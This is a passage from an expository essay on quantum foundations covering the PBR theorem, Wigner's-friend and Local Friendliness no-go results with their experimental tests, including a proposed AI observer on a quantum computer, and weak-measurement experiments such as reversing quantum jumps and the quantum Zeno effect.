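Such a model still needs an explanation of what coordinates the two systems. Nigg and colleagues imagine preparing one on Earth and the other on Mars, with equipment from separate factories. A correlation that always kept them from being in the overlap at the same time would seem very contrived. Mansfield also shows that the gap narrows when experimenters choose at random from many preparations. This is plausible because, if no two of 100 systems can be in the overlap at once, each can be there at most 1 per cent of the time on average. Mansfield's general proof replaces independence with a weaker condition and a symmetry assumption, and shows that the overlap must approach zero as the number of preparations grows.

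Anyone who accepts both of PBR's assumptions must also accept that two batches of systems can differ physically in a way that no measurement can reveal. Suppose one batch is half |0⟩ and half |1⟩, and another is half |+⟩ and half |−⟩. No measurement can distinguish them. In the toy theory, they are physically alike, since each contains ontic states 1 to 4 in equal shares. It is natural to require that indistinguishable batches be physically alike in any theory, a principle physicists call noncontextuality. Under this principle, however, any ontic state that |0⟩ can produce must also occur with |+⟩ or |−⟩, so |0⟩ must overlap with at least one of them, which the PBR theorem rules out. *A contextual advantage for conclusive exclusion* (2025) develops this conflict into a proof that quantum mechanics violates noncontextuality.

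In *On the Status of Quantum State Realism*, Myrvold (2019) derives a similar theorem from a weaker assumption than independence, and argues that it might be reasonable to reject such assumptions if there were strong evidence against real quantum states, but that there is none. Pusey and colleagues do mention a reason for unease about real quantum states, which is that the number of weights in a state doubles with each added two-result system, so a state of 50 such systems has more than a million billion. We would expect this of a table of probabilities, but it is surprising for a physical property.

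### Testing the theorem

No real device has exactly zero probability of giving a particular result, so experiments can only set an upper limit on the overlap. Suppose we receive either |0⟩ or |+⟩ at random. The best measurement identifies the state correctly about 85 per cent of the time. If the two distributions overlapped by more than 0.29, even someone who could see the ontic state would identify it correctly less often. In a maximally ψ-epistemic model, the overlap is exactly 0.29 and fully explains why the two states are hard to tell apart.

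Such a model makes a testable prediction. Both systems are in the overlap in 0.29², or about 8.6 per cent, of runs. In those runs, the device can't avoid the forbidden result for all four combinations at once. Averaged over the combinations, forbidden results must therefore occur in at least a quarter of those runs, or about 2.1 per cent of all runs.

Nigg and colleagues tested this with two calcium ions in an electric trap. They used laser pulses to prepare two states as alike as |0⟩ and |+⟩, then made the joint measurement up to 10,000 times for each combination. Laser light aimed at one ion slightly affected its neighbour, and allowing for this lowered the threshold to 1.83 per cent. Forbidden results occurred in an average of 1.14 ± 0.15 per cent of runs, more than 4.5 standard deviations below the threshold.

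Yang, Yuan and Barnes (2025), in *Experimental Demonstration of the PBR Test on a Superconducting Processor*, repeated the test on IBM's 156-qubit Heron2 "Marrakesh" chip. A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable conditions, like the one in the example state. The team chose 20 pairs of neighbouring qubits, ten with the most accurate connections and ten with the least accurate, and ran each circuit 100,000 times. About 97.5 per cent of these tests passed.

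| Qubits tested | Forbidden results | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs | 0.17 to 0.56% | 2.1 or 2.7%, depending on the noise model |
| Neighbouring groups of five | 0.32 to 0.48% | 0.55 or 0.63% |
| Pair at opposite ends of the chip | 6.3% | 2.1 or 2.7% |

For the best pairs, the figure of 0.17 per cent allows an overlap of at most about 0.08, while a maximally ψ-epistemic model needs 0.29. Pairs farther apart often failed the test, but this doesn't mean their quantum states represented only knowledge, because connecting distant qubits takes extra operations, and each one adds noise.

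Yang and colleagues write that their results rule out the epistemic interpretation of quantum mechanics. This claim is too strong, because they tested only maximally ψ-epistemic models and relied on an assumption of independence. Nigg and colleagues are more careful on both points. Their ions sat close together, so the main reason for treating them as independent was that quantum mechanics describes them that way. They also note that their states weren't perfectly pure, and that it is unclear how much overlap to expect for impure states.

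### Theorems that don't assume independence

Without independence or another added assumption, nobody can rule out all ψ-epistemic models, because physicists have constructed some that reproduce all the quantum predictions for a single system. But Barrett and colleagues proved that overlap can't fully explain why quantum states are hard to tell apart in systems with three or more distinguishable conditions. Leifer, in *ψ-epistemic models are exponentially bad at explaining the distinguishability of quantum states* (2014), found that for some states the explanation gets exponentially worse as systems get larger. Branciard, in *How ψ-epistemic models fail at explaining the indistinguishability of quantum states* (2014), worked out states and measurements for testing this in the laboratory. *Measurements on the reality of the wavefunction* (2014) reports such a test on single photons with three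 or four distinguishable conditions. The test ruled out a full explanation by overlap without assuming that separate preparations are independent.

These results didn't cover a single qubit. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker had constructed a maximally ψ-epistemic model that gives the right probabilities for all standard two-outcome measurements on a qubit. But a qubit also allows three-outcome measurements, which experimenters can make by letting it interact with a second system and then measuring both.

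In *No-go theorem for maximally ψ-epistemic models using two pure states*, Ray, Chaturvedi and Saha (2025) use such measurements in a guessing game. Bob gives Alice one of two quantum states at random. She gains a point for naming it correctly, is penalized for a wrong answer, and gets a small, guaranteed reward if she declines to guess. If overlap completely explained why the states are hard to tell apart, seeing the ontic state would not improve Alice's score. Ray and colleagues prove that for some pairs of states it would. So even for a single qubit, no model can be maximally ψ-epistemic in every task of this kind, though partial overlap remains possible.

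### Consequences for collapse

The PBR theorem does not directly address the collapse rule. According to Pusey and colleagues, if the quantum state is real, either collapse is a poorly defined physical process, or it never happens and every term in the final superposition has a counterpart in reality. Many-worlds and pilot-wave theory are examples of the second option.

The reverse combination is also possible. In the toy theory, states represent only knowledge, but measurements physically disturb the system. An experiment that finds a disturbance therefore does not by itself show that the quantum state is real.

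Given its assumptions, PBR rules out the version of the bookkeeping reading that most resembles looking at a ball in a box, in which different quantum states can describe the same objective condition. It doesn't affect the QBist version. McKeever and Nazir add that someone could accept that quantum states never overlap and still think of them as information. But this view would make the same predictions as a ψ-ontic one and differ from it only in metaphysics.

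We can also run Einstein's argument in reverse. If the right particle's quantum state is part of its real condition, and each measurement has a single result, then the choice of measurement in the left laboratory can change that condition at a distance. This conclusion holds in pilot-wave theory, but the argument doesn't apply to many-worlds, in which measurements don't have single results.

Theories in which consciousness causes a physical collapse also need the quantum state to be real, so PBR removes one possible objection to them. But it gives them no positive support, because the measuring device in the proof responds only to the ontic states of the two systems, whether or not anyone is aware of the result.

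## Thought experiments with an observer inside the experiment

Wigner's 1961 thought experiment places an observer inside the system being measured, whereas the PBR theorem requires no observer. The thought experiment leads to a test that could in principle show whether an observation collapses the quantum state.

### Wigner's friend

A friend of Wigner's sits in a sealed laboratory with a system in the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The friend measures whether it is 0 or 1 and sees each result with probability 1/2. Wigner waits outside and treats the laboratory, friend included, as one isolated quantum system. Unitary evolution takes it to

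(|0⟩ |sees 0⟩ + |1⟩ |sees 1⟩)/√2

Wigner found it absurd that a friend could be in such a state and suspected that consciousness prevents it, but the test for collapse doesn't depend on that view. Wigner acts as a superobserver and runs the laboratory's evolution backwards, then checks whether the system is in the equal superposition again. If no collapse occurred, the reversal restores the starting state and the system passes every time. If the friend's measurement collapsed the state, the laboratory was in |0⟩ |sees 0⟩ or in |1⟩ |sees 1⟩. The reversal leaves the system in |0⟩ or |1⟩, and either state passes with probability (1/√2)² = 1/2.

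A few runs would distinguish these. If every observation caused a collapse, the chance of ten passes in a row would be 1 in 1,024. If collapse occurred in only a fraction p of runs, the system would pass with probability 1 − p/2, so a pass rate of 95 per cent would mean that collapse occurred in at most 10 per cent of runs.

This makes the position of the cut testable, because the predicted probability is 1/2 if the cut lies between the system and the friend, and 1 if it lies beyond the friend.

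The friend might object that anyone who has just seen a definite result should predict 1/2. Engineer and Baumann (2025), in *Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios*, consider a more cautious friend, who ignores which result occurred, assigns the laboratory an even mixture of the two, and also predicts 1/2. Wigner predicts 1, so at most one of them can match the observed frequencies. But if Wigner can't control the air and light in the laboratory, decoherence leads both of them to predict 1/2.

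David Deutsch added a step to the experiment, which *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (Walleghem, 2026) also describes. Before the reversal, the friend sends out a note that reads "I see a definite single-valued outcome" but doesn't give the outcome. The note is the same in both terms of the superposition, so it doesn't destroy the interference. Wigner can therefore have the friend's report of a single result and still find that the test always passes. Nobody can learn the result afterwards, because the reversal also erases the friend's memory of it.

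A pass would show that the friend's observation didn't collapse the state, but it wouldn't rule out that the friend had a single result. Pilot-wave theory, for example, predicts a pass even though the particles in the friend's brain have definite positions throughout. Physicists have had to add more observers to draw any conclusions about the result itself.

### Frauchiger and Renner's argument

Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner published the best-known of these arguments in 2018. They showed that three assumptions lead to a contradiction:

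- Quantum theory applies to everything, including laboratories with people in them. If it gives a result probability 1, anyone who uses the theory can be certain of that result.
- People who use the theory can adopt each other's conclusions. If Ursula is certain that Bob is certain of something, then Ursula can be certain of it too.
- Each measurement has only one result for the person who makes it.

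In the version that Walleghem presents, Alice and Bob are in separate sealed laboratories. Ursula is the superobserver for Alice's laboratory, and Wigner for Bob's. Alice and Bob share two particles in the state

(|0⟩ |0⟩ + |1⟩ |0⟩ + |1⟩ |1⟩)/√3

with Alice's particle written first. Each of them measures 0 or 1. Ursula and Wigner then each make a measurement on a whole laboratory, with these two results:

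fail: (|0⟩ |sees 0⟩ + |1⟩ |sees 1⟩)/√2

ok: (|0⟩ |sees 0⟩ − |1⟩ |sees 1⟩)/√2

The Born rule gives a probability of 1/12 that both get "ok". Suppose this happens. Ursula can then reason as follows:

1. If Bob had seen 0, Alice's laboratory would have been in the "fail" state. Ursula got "ok", so Bob saw 1.
2. The shared state has only one term in which Bob's particle is 1, and Alice's is also 1 in that term. So Bob, having seen 1, was certain that Alice saw 1.
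3. If Alice saw 1, Bob's particle was in an equal superposition, and Bob's measurement put his laboratory in the "fail" state. So Alice was certain that Wigner would get "fail".

By the second assumption, Ursula should also be certain that Wigner got "fail", but he got "ok".

Many critics object to how the argument treats Alice. In step 3, Alice predicts Wigner's result as if seeing 1 had collapsed the shared state, but in step 1, Ursula treats Alice's laboratory as still in a superposition. Using unitary evolution for both laboratories throughout gives a probability of 1/12 and no contradiction. Alice's prediction would be reliable if Ursula left the laboratory alone, but she doesn't. This objection seems right, but it is a reason to reject one of the proof's assumptions rather than evidence of an error in the proof. It implies that people can't always pass on certainties to each other once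 a superobserver has interfered with one of them.

Another objection is that by the end Alice and Bob no longer have the memories on which they based their conclusions. Walleghem answers it with a version in which nobody inside a laboratory has to reason. Ursula infers from her "ok" that Bob saw 1, and Wigner infers from his "ok" that Alice saw 0. A bystander, Zeno, knows that Alice never sees 0 when Bob sees 1. We could test each of these statements by stopping the experiment early, but no single run can test them all. Ursula's measurement destroys the record of what Alice saw, so the contradiction is about results that nobody can look up any more.

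Related arguments reach similar conclusions. *Extended Wigner's friend paradoxes do not require nonlocal correlations* (2023) constructs a Wigner's friend paradox without correlations that violate Bell's inequalities, but requires an additional assumption. According to *A no-go theorem for the persistent reality of Wigner's friend's perception* (2020), under assumptions that seem natural, what a friend perceives before and after Wigner's intervention cannot belong to the same reality.

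The contradiction does not arise in collapse theories, because laboratories with people in them do not evolve unitarily, or in many-worlds, because a measurement has more than one result. QBists and supporters of relational quantum mechanics reject the assumption that agents can always adopt each other's conclusions, because they think a certainty holds only for one agent or relative to one system. In pilot-wave theory, Alice's prediction can be wrong, because what Ursula does to one laboratory can instantly affect the other.

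### The Local Friendliness theorem

Frauchiger and Renner's argument is about people who reason with quantum theory. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, instead derived a limit on statistics that holds in any theory satisfying their assumptions. They built on a set-up by the physicist Časlav Brukner, whose own theorem assigned definite results even to measurements that nobody made. Critics could reject that assumption and leave the friends' observations out of it. Bong and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2020, assumed less:

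- Absoluteness of observed events: what an observer sees is a single event, and it isn't relative to anyone or anything.
- No superdeterminism: a freely chosen measurement setting is uncorrelated with events before the choice.
- Locality: a freely chosen setting doesn't change the probability of an event too far away for light to reach it in time.

They call the combination "Local Friendliness". The simplest test needs only one friend. Alice, in a sealed laboratory, measures one of two entangled particles. Ursula then chooses between two settings. With setting 1, she opens the door and asks Alice for the result. With setting 2, she undoes Alice's measurement and makes a different one on the particle. Bob, who is now far away and in no sealed room, chooses between two measurements on the other particle. Each result counts as +1 or −1. If A₁ and A₂ are Ursula's results for her two settings,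 B₁ and B₂ are Bob's, and ⟨A₁B₁⟩ is the average of the product A₁B₁, Local Friendliness implies

−⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0

To see why, we can consider the runs in which Ursula undoes Alice's measurement. Absoluteness implies that Alice still saw some result c, although no record of it remains. The other two assumptions imply that c is correlated with Bob's results just as it is when Ursula asks Alice. So we can use c for A₁ and Ursula's own result a for A₂. If Bob gets b, the terms for his setting 1 add up to −b(c + a), and those for his setting 2 add up to b(c − a). When c and a are equal, setting 1 contributes at most 2 and setting 2 contributes nothing. When they are opposite, setting 1 contributes nothing and setting 2 contributes at most 2. Bob's choice can't affect how often c and a agree, so the four averages add up to at most 2.

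For a suitable entangled pair and suitable measurements, quantum mechanics predicts that each of the four terms contributes 1/√2. The left side is then 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, which violates the inequality. If Alice's observation collapses the state, the two terms with A₂ drop to zero for the same measurements, and the left side is about −0.59. The inequality therefore holds if collapse occurs at the friend.

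In this simple case, the formula is the same as a Bell inequality. But deriving Bell's inequality requires assuming that hidden local factors explain the results, whereas c is something Alice actually saw. With three settings on each side, the two kinds of limit differ, and Bong and colleagues found quantum correlations that violate a Bell inequality but are compatible with Local Friendliness. Local Friendliness is therefore harder to violate than a Bell inequality, and violating it rules out more theories.

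Haddara and Cavalcanti (2022) extended the theorem in *A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, proving a version that uses only which events are possible, not their probabilities. Walleghem's *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios* (2026) applies the idea to choices. Two friends in sealed laboratories each choose 0 or 1, and Wigner sometimes performs the PBR theorem's joint measurement on both laboratories. The quantum predictions then conflict with locality and the assumption that each friend made one absolute choice.

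The table shows what each position would give up, and what it predicts for Wigner's original test on a human friend.

| Position | What it gives up | Chance of passing Wigner's test |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | Unitary evolution of the friend | 1/2 |
| Consciousness causes collapse | Unitary evolution of a conscious friend | 1/2 |
| Many-worlds | Absoluteness of observed events | 1 |
| QBism and relational quantum mechanics | Absoluteness of observed events | 1 |
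| Pilot-wave theory | Locality | 1 |
| Superdeterministic and retrocausal models | No superdeterminism | 1 |

The theorem refutes no established interpretation, because none has to keep all three assumptions and unitary evolution for observers. But it does rule out one attractive position, so *Reassessing the strength of a class of Wigner's friend no-go theorems* (2022) goes too far in arguing that such theorems put no significant constraints on physical reality. Someone could respond to Bell's theorem by saying that measurement results are random, that unperformed measurements have no results, and that distant choices still make no difference to local probabilities. If quantum mechanics is also right about observers, that person must now deny that what a friend sees is absolute.

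### Photons as friends

Massimiliano Proietti and colleagues carried out the first laboratory version in 2019, with six photons. Each friend was a single photon that "observed" another photon by becoming entangled with it. They tested Brukner's inequality, which has a limit of 2, and measured 2.42 ± 0.08, a violation of about five standard deviations. Quantum mechanics allows up to 2.83.

Bong and colleagues tested their own inequalities with pairs of photons. They measured each photon's polarisation, and its path through the apparatus served as the friend. Sending photons with different polarisations along different paths made a record, and recombining the paths erased it. For the single-friend inequality above, their set-up could in theory exceed the limit by 0.38. Their results violated every type of inequality they tested, and for some states they could violate a Bell inequality without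 violating any Local Friendliness inequality.

The results of both experiments agree with quantum mechanics, but it is doubtful that either experiment contained an observer. A photon's path counts as an observer if observing a system only requires gaining information about it. Supporters of relational quantum mechanics accept this, but Brukner argued in 2021 that qubits are not observers. Anyone who agrees with him can keep all three assumptions, because the friends in these experiments would not have observed anything.

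### An AI as the friend

Almost everyone would accept a human friend as an observer, but nobody knows how to isolate a person completely or reverse everything that happens in a brain. In 2023, Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel proposed using a human-level AI running on a quantum computer, inside a simulated environment. A quantum computer's operations are reversible, so Ursula could run the program backwards and erase the AI's memory of what it saw. An AI on ordinary chips wouldn't work, because the chips give off heat and leave other traces that would carry information about the result.

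They also changed the theorem's assumptions to suit such a friend. They count anything that has thoughts as an observer, and they assume that a program that thinks as well as a person has thoughts just as real. Someone who doubts this could still reject the experiment's conclusion.

The main obstacle is hardware. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (Zeng, Labib and Russo, 2024) estimates that the proposal would need about 10¹⁹ logical qubits (qubits protected against errors) and about 10¹⁴ operations in sequence. IBM's Marrakesh chip has 156 qubits without that protection. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (Laux and Cavalcanti, 2026) notes that AI has advanced remarkably since the proposal, while quantum computers are still far from what it requires.

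### Larger friends on today's quantum computers

Zeng and colleagues started on the long route towards such a friend. To measure how much a friend resembles an observer, they chose the "branch factor", which is roughly the number of basic operations needed to make the friend's two memory states interfere, minus the number needed to tell them apart. Both numbers matter because a good record should be easy to read but hard to put back into a detectable superposition.

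Their friends were rows of qubits that all read 0 or all read 1. For n qubits, the branch factor is n − 1, so it is zero for a single photon. They violated the inequality with up to five qubits (branch factor 4) on IBM's Torino processor, and with 17 qubits (branch factor 16) on Quantinuum's H1-1, which uses trapped ions. Noise limits the branch factor at which violations can occur. In their simulations, an error rate of 2 per cent per operation allowed violations up to branch factor 9, and 3 per cent only up to 4.

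Nobody knows the branch factor of a human brain, or even of a photon detector. A large branch factor may be necessary for an observer, but it can hardly be sufficient, since 17 qubits that all hold the same bit contain no more information about the system than a single qubit does.

Laux and Cavalcanti gave their friends something to do instead. They ran four simple programs on the Marrakesh chip, each with a memory of one or two qubits. The Reflex Agent records a result and sets a switch to match. The Guessing Agent records a result and predicts the next one, which should be right 75 per cent of the time and was right in 71.5 per cent of runs. The two betting programs stake money on the next result. One always stakes 3/4 of a unit, while the other stakes 1/4 or 3/4 depending on what it has just recorded. All four violated the inequality:

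| Friend | Amount above the limit of 0 |
|---|---|
| Reflex Agent | 0.465 ± 0.009 |
| Guessing Agent | 0.435 ± 0.013 |
| Always-3/4 Agent | 0.378 ± 0.019 |
| Betting Agent | 0.306 ± 0.012 |

The circuit is an "agent" only in a weak sense, because it follows a betting policy that Laux and Cavalcanti worked out in advance. Ursula may also misread the friend's record, which raises the limit from 0 to 4ε, where ε is the probability of a misreading. Laux and Cavalcanti estimated ε at about 0.02, so the limit is no more than about 0.1, still well below all four results.

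The violation shrinks as the friend becomes more elaborate, which could happen if more capable observers were more likely to cause collapse. But the more elaborate programs use more operations, and each adds noise. Laux and Cavalcanti think ordinary noise can explain the decline, though their data can't exclude an additional effect. Their experiment also doesn't enforce locality, because everything happens on one chip. To rule out signals at the speed of light, the two sides would have to be about 1.8 kilometres apart. The chip also generated the choices of settings, which are supposed to be free.

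In *Wigner's Friend as a Circuit*, Altman (2026) tested the unitary description of a laboratory without using a Local Friendliness inequality. The experiment ran a five-qubit circuit 20,000 times on another IBM processor. One measure of interference, ideally 1, was 0.84, compared with about 0.90 in a simulation of the device's known noise. Altman attributes the shortfall to noise and says the experiment doesn't distinguish between interpretations.

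Cladera-Rosselló, Horvat and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Quantum Computation in a Wigner's Friend Framework*, showed how Wigner could use the superposition for computation. Wigner sends the friend a message that tells her which simple operation to perform on some bits, such as flipping one of them. The message is in a superposition of different instructions, but the friend reads only one. Wigner then erases her memory of it, changes the message and sends it again. By repeating this, he can carry out any quantum computation, although the friend's operations alone couldn't do everything an ordinary computer can. The method would fail if reading the message collapsed the state. They demonstrated its basic step with single photons and obtained the intended operation with an average accuracy of 98.9 per cent. The "friend" was again the photon's path, so the experiment didn't test whether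 collapse occurs in larger observers.

### What a full experiment could tell us

If someone eventually ran Wigner's test on a human-level AI and it passed in nearly every run, that would show that an observation by such a system doesn't collapse the quantum state. The result would rule out theories that predict collapse for that hardware or for anything that thinks. It wouldn't rule out the idea that consciousness causes collapse, because supporters could say the AI wasn't conscious. It also wouldn't help us choose among the interpretations without physical collapse, because they all predict a pass.

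A pass rate of 1/2 would be harder to interpret. Collapse could cause it, but so could a single stray photon that carries the result out of Ursula's control. Engineer and Baumann simulated friends made of increasing numbers of qubits in an environment that causes decoherence. As the friend grew, the effects that distinguish Wigner's predictions from the friend's faded, even though the simulation involved no collapse. So even if Local Friendliness violations stopped at some branch factor, as Zeng and colleagues suggest they might, that alone wouldn't establish collapse.

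Experimenters could get better evidence by also running a control program on the same machine. It would use as many qubits and operations as the AI and record the same result, but it wouldn't perceive or reason about anything. If the control passed and the AI failed on different kinds of hardware, after thorough checks for leaks, that would be strong evidence that collapse depends on something about observers. If both failed beyond a certain mass or size, that would instead suggest a physical collapse unrelated to observers.

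A clear violation of Local Friendliness, with an accepted observer, distant laboratories and independently chosen settings, would show that at least one of the three assumptions is false, but not which one. The friend's result might be relative to the friend, or it might be absolute and subject to influences from far away. Only someone confident of locality and free choice could conclude that it is relative.

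Even if outcomes were relative to observers, that wouldn't make them mind-dependent. The friend would still see 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, whatever the friend hoped to see.

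## Experiments that follow a system while it is measured

Nobody can yet run Wigner's test on a person, but physicists can measure a single qubit slowly enough to follow the change in its state, stop it partway and sometimes undo it. These experiments help separate the effects of the measuring interaction from changes that occur only when a person or a machine uses the measurement record.

### Turning a noisy signal into a quantum state

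Murch, Weber and colleagues (2013), in *Observing single quantum trajectories of a superconducting qubit*, put a qubit made from a superconducting circuit inside a copper cavity and reflected weak microwaves off it. The phase of the reflected microwaves depends slightly on whether the qubit is in |0⟩ or |1⟩. An amplifier turns this phase difference into a small voltage difference, but noise hides most of it. Even after 1.8 microseconds (millionths of a second), the average voltages for |0⟩ and |1⟩ were less than two standard deviations apart.

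Each run began with the qubit in the equal superposition. Suppose the voltage so far is 16/9 times as likely for a qubit in |1⟩ as for one in |0⟩. Bayes' rule then changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to

P(0) = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36 and P(1) = 16/(9 + 16) = 0.64

If the detector had caught the whole signal, the qubit would be in the example state, 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩. More signal could push it further towards |1⟩ or back again. Murch and colleagues updated the state every 16 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and in one run the qubit returned almost to its starting state three times. Their detection efficiency was 49 per cent. The lost signal carries information about the qubit, so the off-diagonal entries are smaller than they would be with perfect detection.

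The experimenters couldn't check the calculated state within a single run, because a strong measurement would have ended the superposition. Instead they stopped each run at a chosen time, measured the qubit, and grouped runs with nearly the same average voltage. The results in each group closely matched the calculated state. So physicists can calculate the smooth path of a qubit's state and verify it over many runs, but they can't observe it in a single run.

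The amplifier can also pick out a different part of the signal, which carries information about the number of photons in the cavity but none about 0 or 1. The calculated probabilities then stay at 0.5 each, while the relative phase of |0⟩ and |1⟩ drifts. Because the amplifier acts on microwaves that have already left the cavity, no-signalling implies that someone who ignores the voltage would find the same loss of interference with either setting.

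### Two records of the same qubit

In *Dynamics of a qubit while simultaneously monitoring its relaxation and dephasing*, Ficheux, Jezouin and colleagues (2017) used two detectors on separate lines. One received microwaves that had passed through the cavity, which carry information that helps distinguish the qubit's 0 and 1 states. The other received microwaves that the qubit emits as it loses energy. For each of 1.5 million runs, the team could calculate the qubit's state from either record or from both.

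When the experimenters monitored the qubit strongly through the cavity, the cavity and emission records gave very different states. According to the cavity record, the qubit was usually close to |0⟩ or |1⟩ and occasionally switched between them, while the emission record had it staying close to an even mixture. Using both records gave a more definite state than either alone.

Two people who each have one record can assign different states to the same system and both be right. Dziarmaga, Dalvit and Zurek explain in *Conditional Quantum Dynamics with Several Observers* that the state one observer should assign is an average of the states that someone with all the records would assign. For example, suppose Alice's record gives a 0.64 chance of getting 1. Someone who also had Bob's record might give a chance of 0.9 in half of these runs and 0.38 in the other half. The average is 0.64, so Alice's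 prediction is correct over all these runs, and the other person's predictions are correct within each half. Ficheux and colleagues compared their calculated states with strong measurements in 30 configurations and found that the two agreed.

Alice's and Bob's states also meet the compatibility condition that Mermin defended, because contradictory records never occur together.

A person's estimate of a past state can also improve later. *Tracking Quantum Dynamics in an Optical Cavity for Recovering Purity and Squeezing* (2025) describes "smoothing", in which Alice estimates the state at a given moment using her record from both before and after it. She is estimating the state that someone with both her record and that of a hidden observer, Bob, would assign. Her estimate changes as her later data arrive, although the earlier event is over.

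### Catching a quantum jump

In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that atoms jump between energy levels, an idea Schrödinger strongly opposed. Minev, Mundhada and colleagues followed such a jump in an artificial atom (*To catch and reverse a quantum jump mid-flight*, 2018). The atom is a superconducting circuit with a ground level, a "bright" level and a "dark" level. A strong microwave drive keeps moving it between ground and bright, and a much weaker one occasionally takes it from ground to dark. The detector registers only whether the atom is in the bright level, and it records a click each time the atom leaves that level.

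When the clicks stop for a long time, the atom has jumped to the dark level. These jumps came at random, about 220 microseconds apart on average. To study a jump in progress, the team used an electronic controller that waited for a click followed by a chosen period of silence, then switched off the drives and measured the atom. The atom was nearly always in the ground level after less than 2 microseconds of silence, and nearly always in the dark level after more than 10. In between, it was in a superposition whose weights changed smoothly, with the two levels equally likely at 3.95 microseconds. The team reconstructed this path from 6.8 million runs and found that all completed jumps followed essentially the same path.

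Silence is evidence that the atom is in the dark level. Suppose the weak drive has given the dark level a 1 per cent probability, and a certain length of silence is 99 times as likely from the dark level as from the ground level. By Bayes' rule, the two levels are then equally probable after that silence. The weak drive is needed only to start the jump. When the team turned the drive off after 2 microseconds, the jump continued.

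The controller could also reverse the jump. At the halfway point, it applied a pulse that returned the atom to the ground level with 83.1 per cent success. A pulse with the opposite phase completed the jump with 82.0 per cent success. When the controller applied the pulse at random times, without using the record, the reversal failed.

So this kind of jump takes time, and a machine can intervene before it finishes. But the smooth path describes the atom only while there are no clicks. About half of the jumps that reach the halfway point go on to completion. A click interrupts the rest, and nobody can predict which ones, so the experiment doesn't remove the randomness. It also tracks the atom's gradual change only in the absence of clicks, and doesn't track a click itself in stages.

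Minev and colleagues think their results support treating the state inferred from the measurement record as an "objective, generalized degree of freedom". It is objective in that anyone with the same record should calculate the same state and can use it to reverse the jump. But the atom might not have that state independently of the detector. Wiseman and Gambetta note in *Are dynamical quantum jumps detector-dependent?* (2011) that, according to quantum theory, an atom's state can either jump or drift randomly, depending on how a distant detector measures the light the atom has emitted.

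In one proposed test, Alice chooses between two ways of detecting an atom's light while Bob measures the atom. If the atom always had its own pure state, regardless of Alice's choice, there would be a limit on how well the two methods together could predict Bob's results. Quantum mechanics predicts a violation of this limit if the detectors are at least about 58 per cent efficient. *Quantum Jumps Are More Quantum Than Quantum Diffusion* (Daryanoosh, 2013) proposes another version that needs only 37 per cent efficiency. A violation would show that the atom has no pure state independent of the distant detector.

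### Undoing part of a measurement

In 2006 Alexander Korotkov and Andrew Jordan proposed a way to reverse a partial collapse, and Katz and colleagues carried it out in *Uncollapsing of a quantum state in a superconducting phase qubit* (2008). They briefly lowered an energy barrier so that a qubit in |1⟩ would escape with probability p, while one in |0⟩ would stay. If the qubit didn't escape, that was evidence for |0⟩, and its state shifted toward |0⟩.

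Suppose the qubit starts in the example state and p is 0.5. If it doesn't escape, the weight of |1⟩ shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from 0.8 to about 0.57. After rescaling, the probability of 0 has risen from 0.36 to about 0.53. A pulse then swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, and a second partial measurement of the same strength follows. If the qubit again doesn't escape, the other weight has now shrunk by the same factor, from 0.6 to about 0.42. The weights are back in their original proportion:

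0.57 : 0.42 ≈ 0.8 : 0.6

The qubit is back in its starting state except for the swap, which another pulse could undo. The two pieces of evidence cancel, so the full record no longer favours either result.

The procedure succeeds with probability 1 − p, whatever the starting state. Katz and colleagues tested it on four starting states. For p below 0.6, the fidelity, or closeness to perfect recovery, was more than 70 per cent. At higher p, the qubit's natural loss of energy spoiled more of the remaining runs. *Reversing the Weak Quantum Measurement for a Photonic Qubit* (2009) reports a similar reversal with a photon.

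If the qubit had jumped fully to |0⟩ when it first failed to escape, the original weights would have been lost. Partial collapse is therefore not all-or-nothing, and it can sometimes be reversed. This doesn't rule out an instantaneous collapse in a complete measurement, because the chance of reversal falls to zero when p is 1. Supporters of physical collapse can also argue that no collapse had yet occurred, because the equipment didn't register whether the qubit had escaped until later.

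### The quantum Zeno effect

In 1977 Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan showed that sufficiently frequent measurements should stop a quantum system from changing. They named this after Zeno, the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about motion. At first, the system's chance of leaving its state grows as the square of the elapsed time. Halving the time cuts the chance to a quarter, so two half-length intervals separated by a measurement give about half the original chance.

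Itano, Heinzen and colleagues (1990), in *Quantum Zeno effect*, tested this on about 5,000 beryllium ions. They applied a 256-millisecond radio pulse, which on its own would move every ion from level 1 to level 2. During it they sent in n short pulses of laser light, which an ion scatters in level 1 but not in level 2. If each laser pulse removes the off-diagonal entries and leaves the probabilities alone, the chance of ending in level 2 is

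½ [1 − cosⁿ(π/n)]

The fuller calculation in the table also allows for the length of the laser pulses and their side effects.

| Laser pulses | Simple formula | Fuller calculation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.335 |
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.103 |
| 64 | 0.037 | 0.006 | −0.006 |

The observed values have an uncertainty of about 0.02, which is how one of them can be slightly negative.

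Itano and colleagues wrote that measurements slow the ions down by collapsing the wave function. The physicist Leslie Ballentine objected in 1991 that the laser pulses strongly disturb the ions, and that this explains the result without collapse. The calculation supports this objection, because it requires only the unread update, which the interaction with light already produces. The team replied that collapse was not essential and that any interpretation with the same predictions was valid, according to Itano's *Perspectives on the quantum Zeno paradox*. Namiki and Pascazio likewise conclude in *Quantum Zeno effect in the measurement problem* that observing the effect is not necessarily evidence for collapse.

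The scattered light doesn't have to be observed either. Each ion in level 1 scattered about 72 photons per pulse, and the equipment could detect only about 2 in every 10,000. Itano and colleagues noted that the presence of a working detector made no difference.

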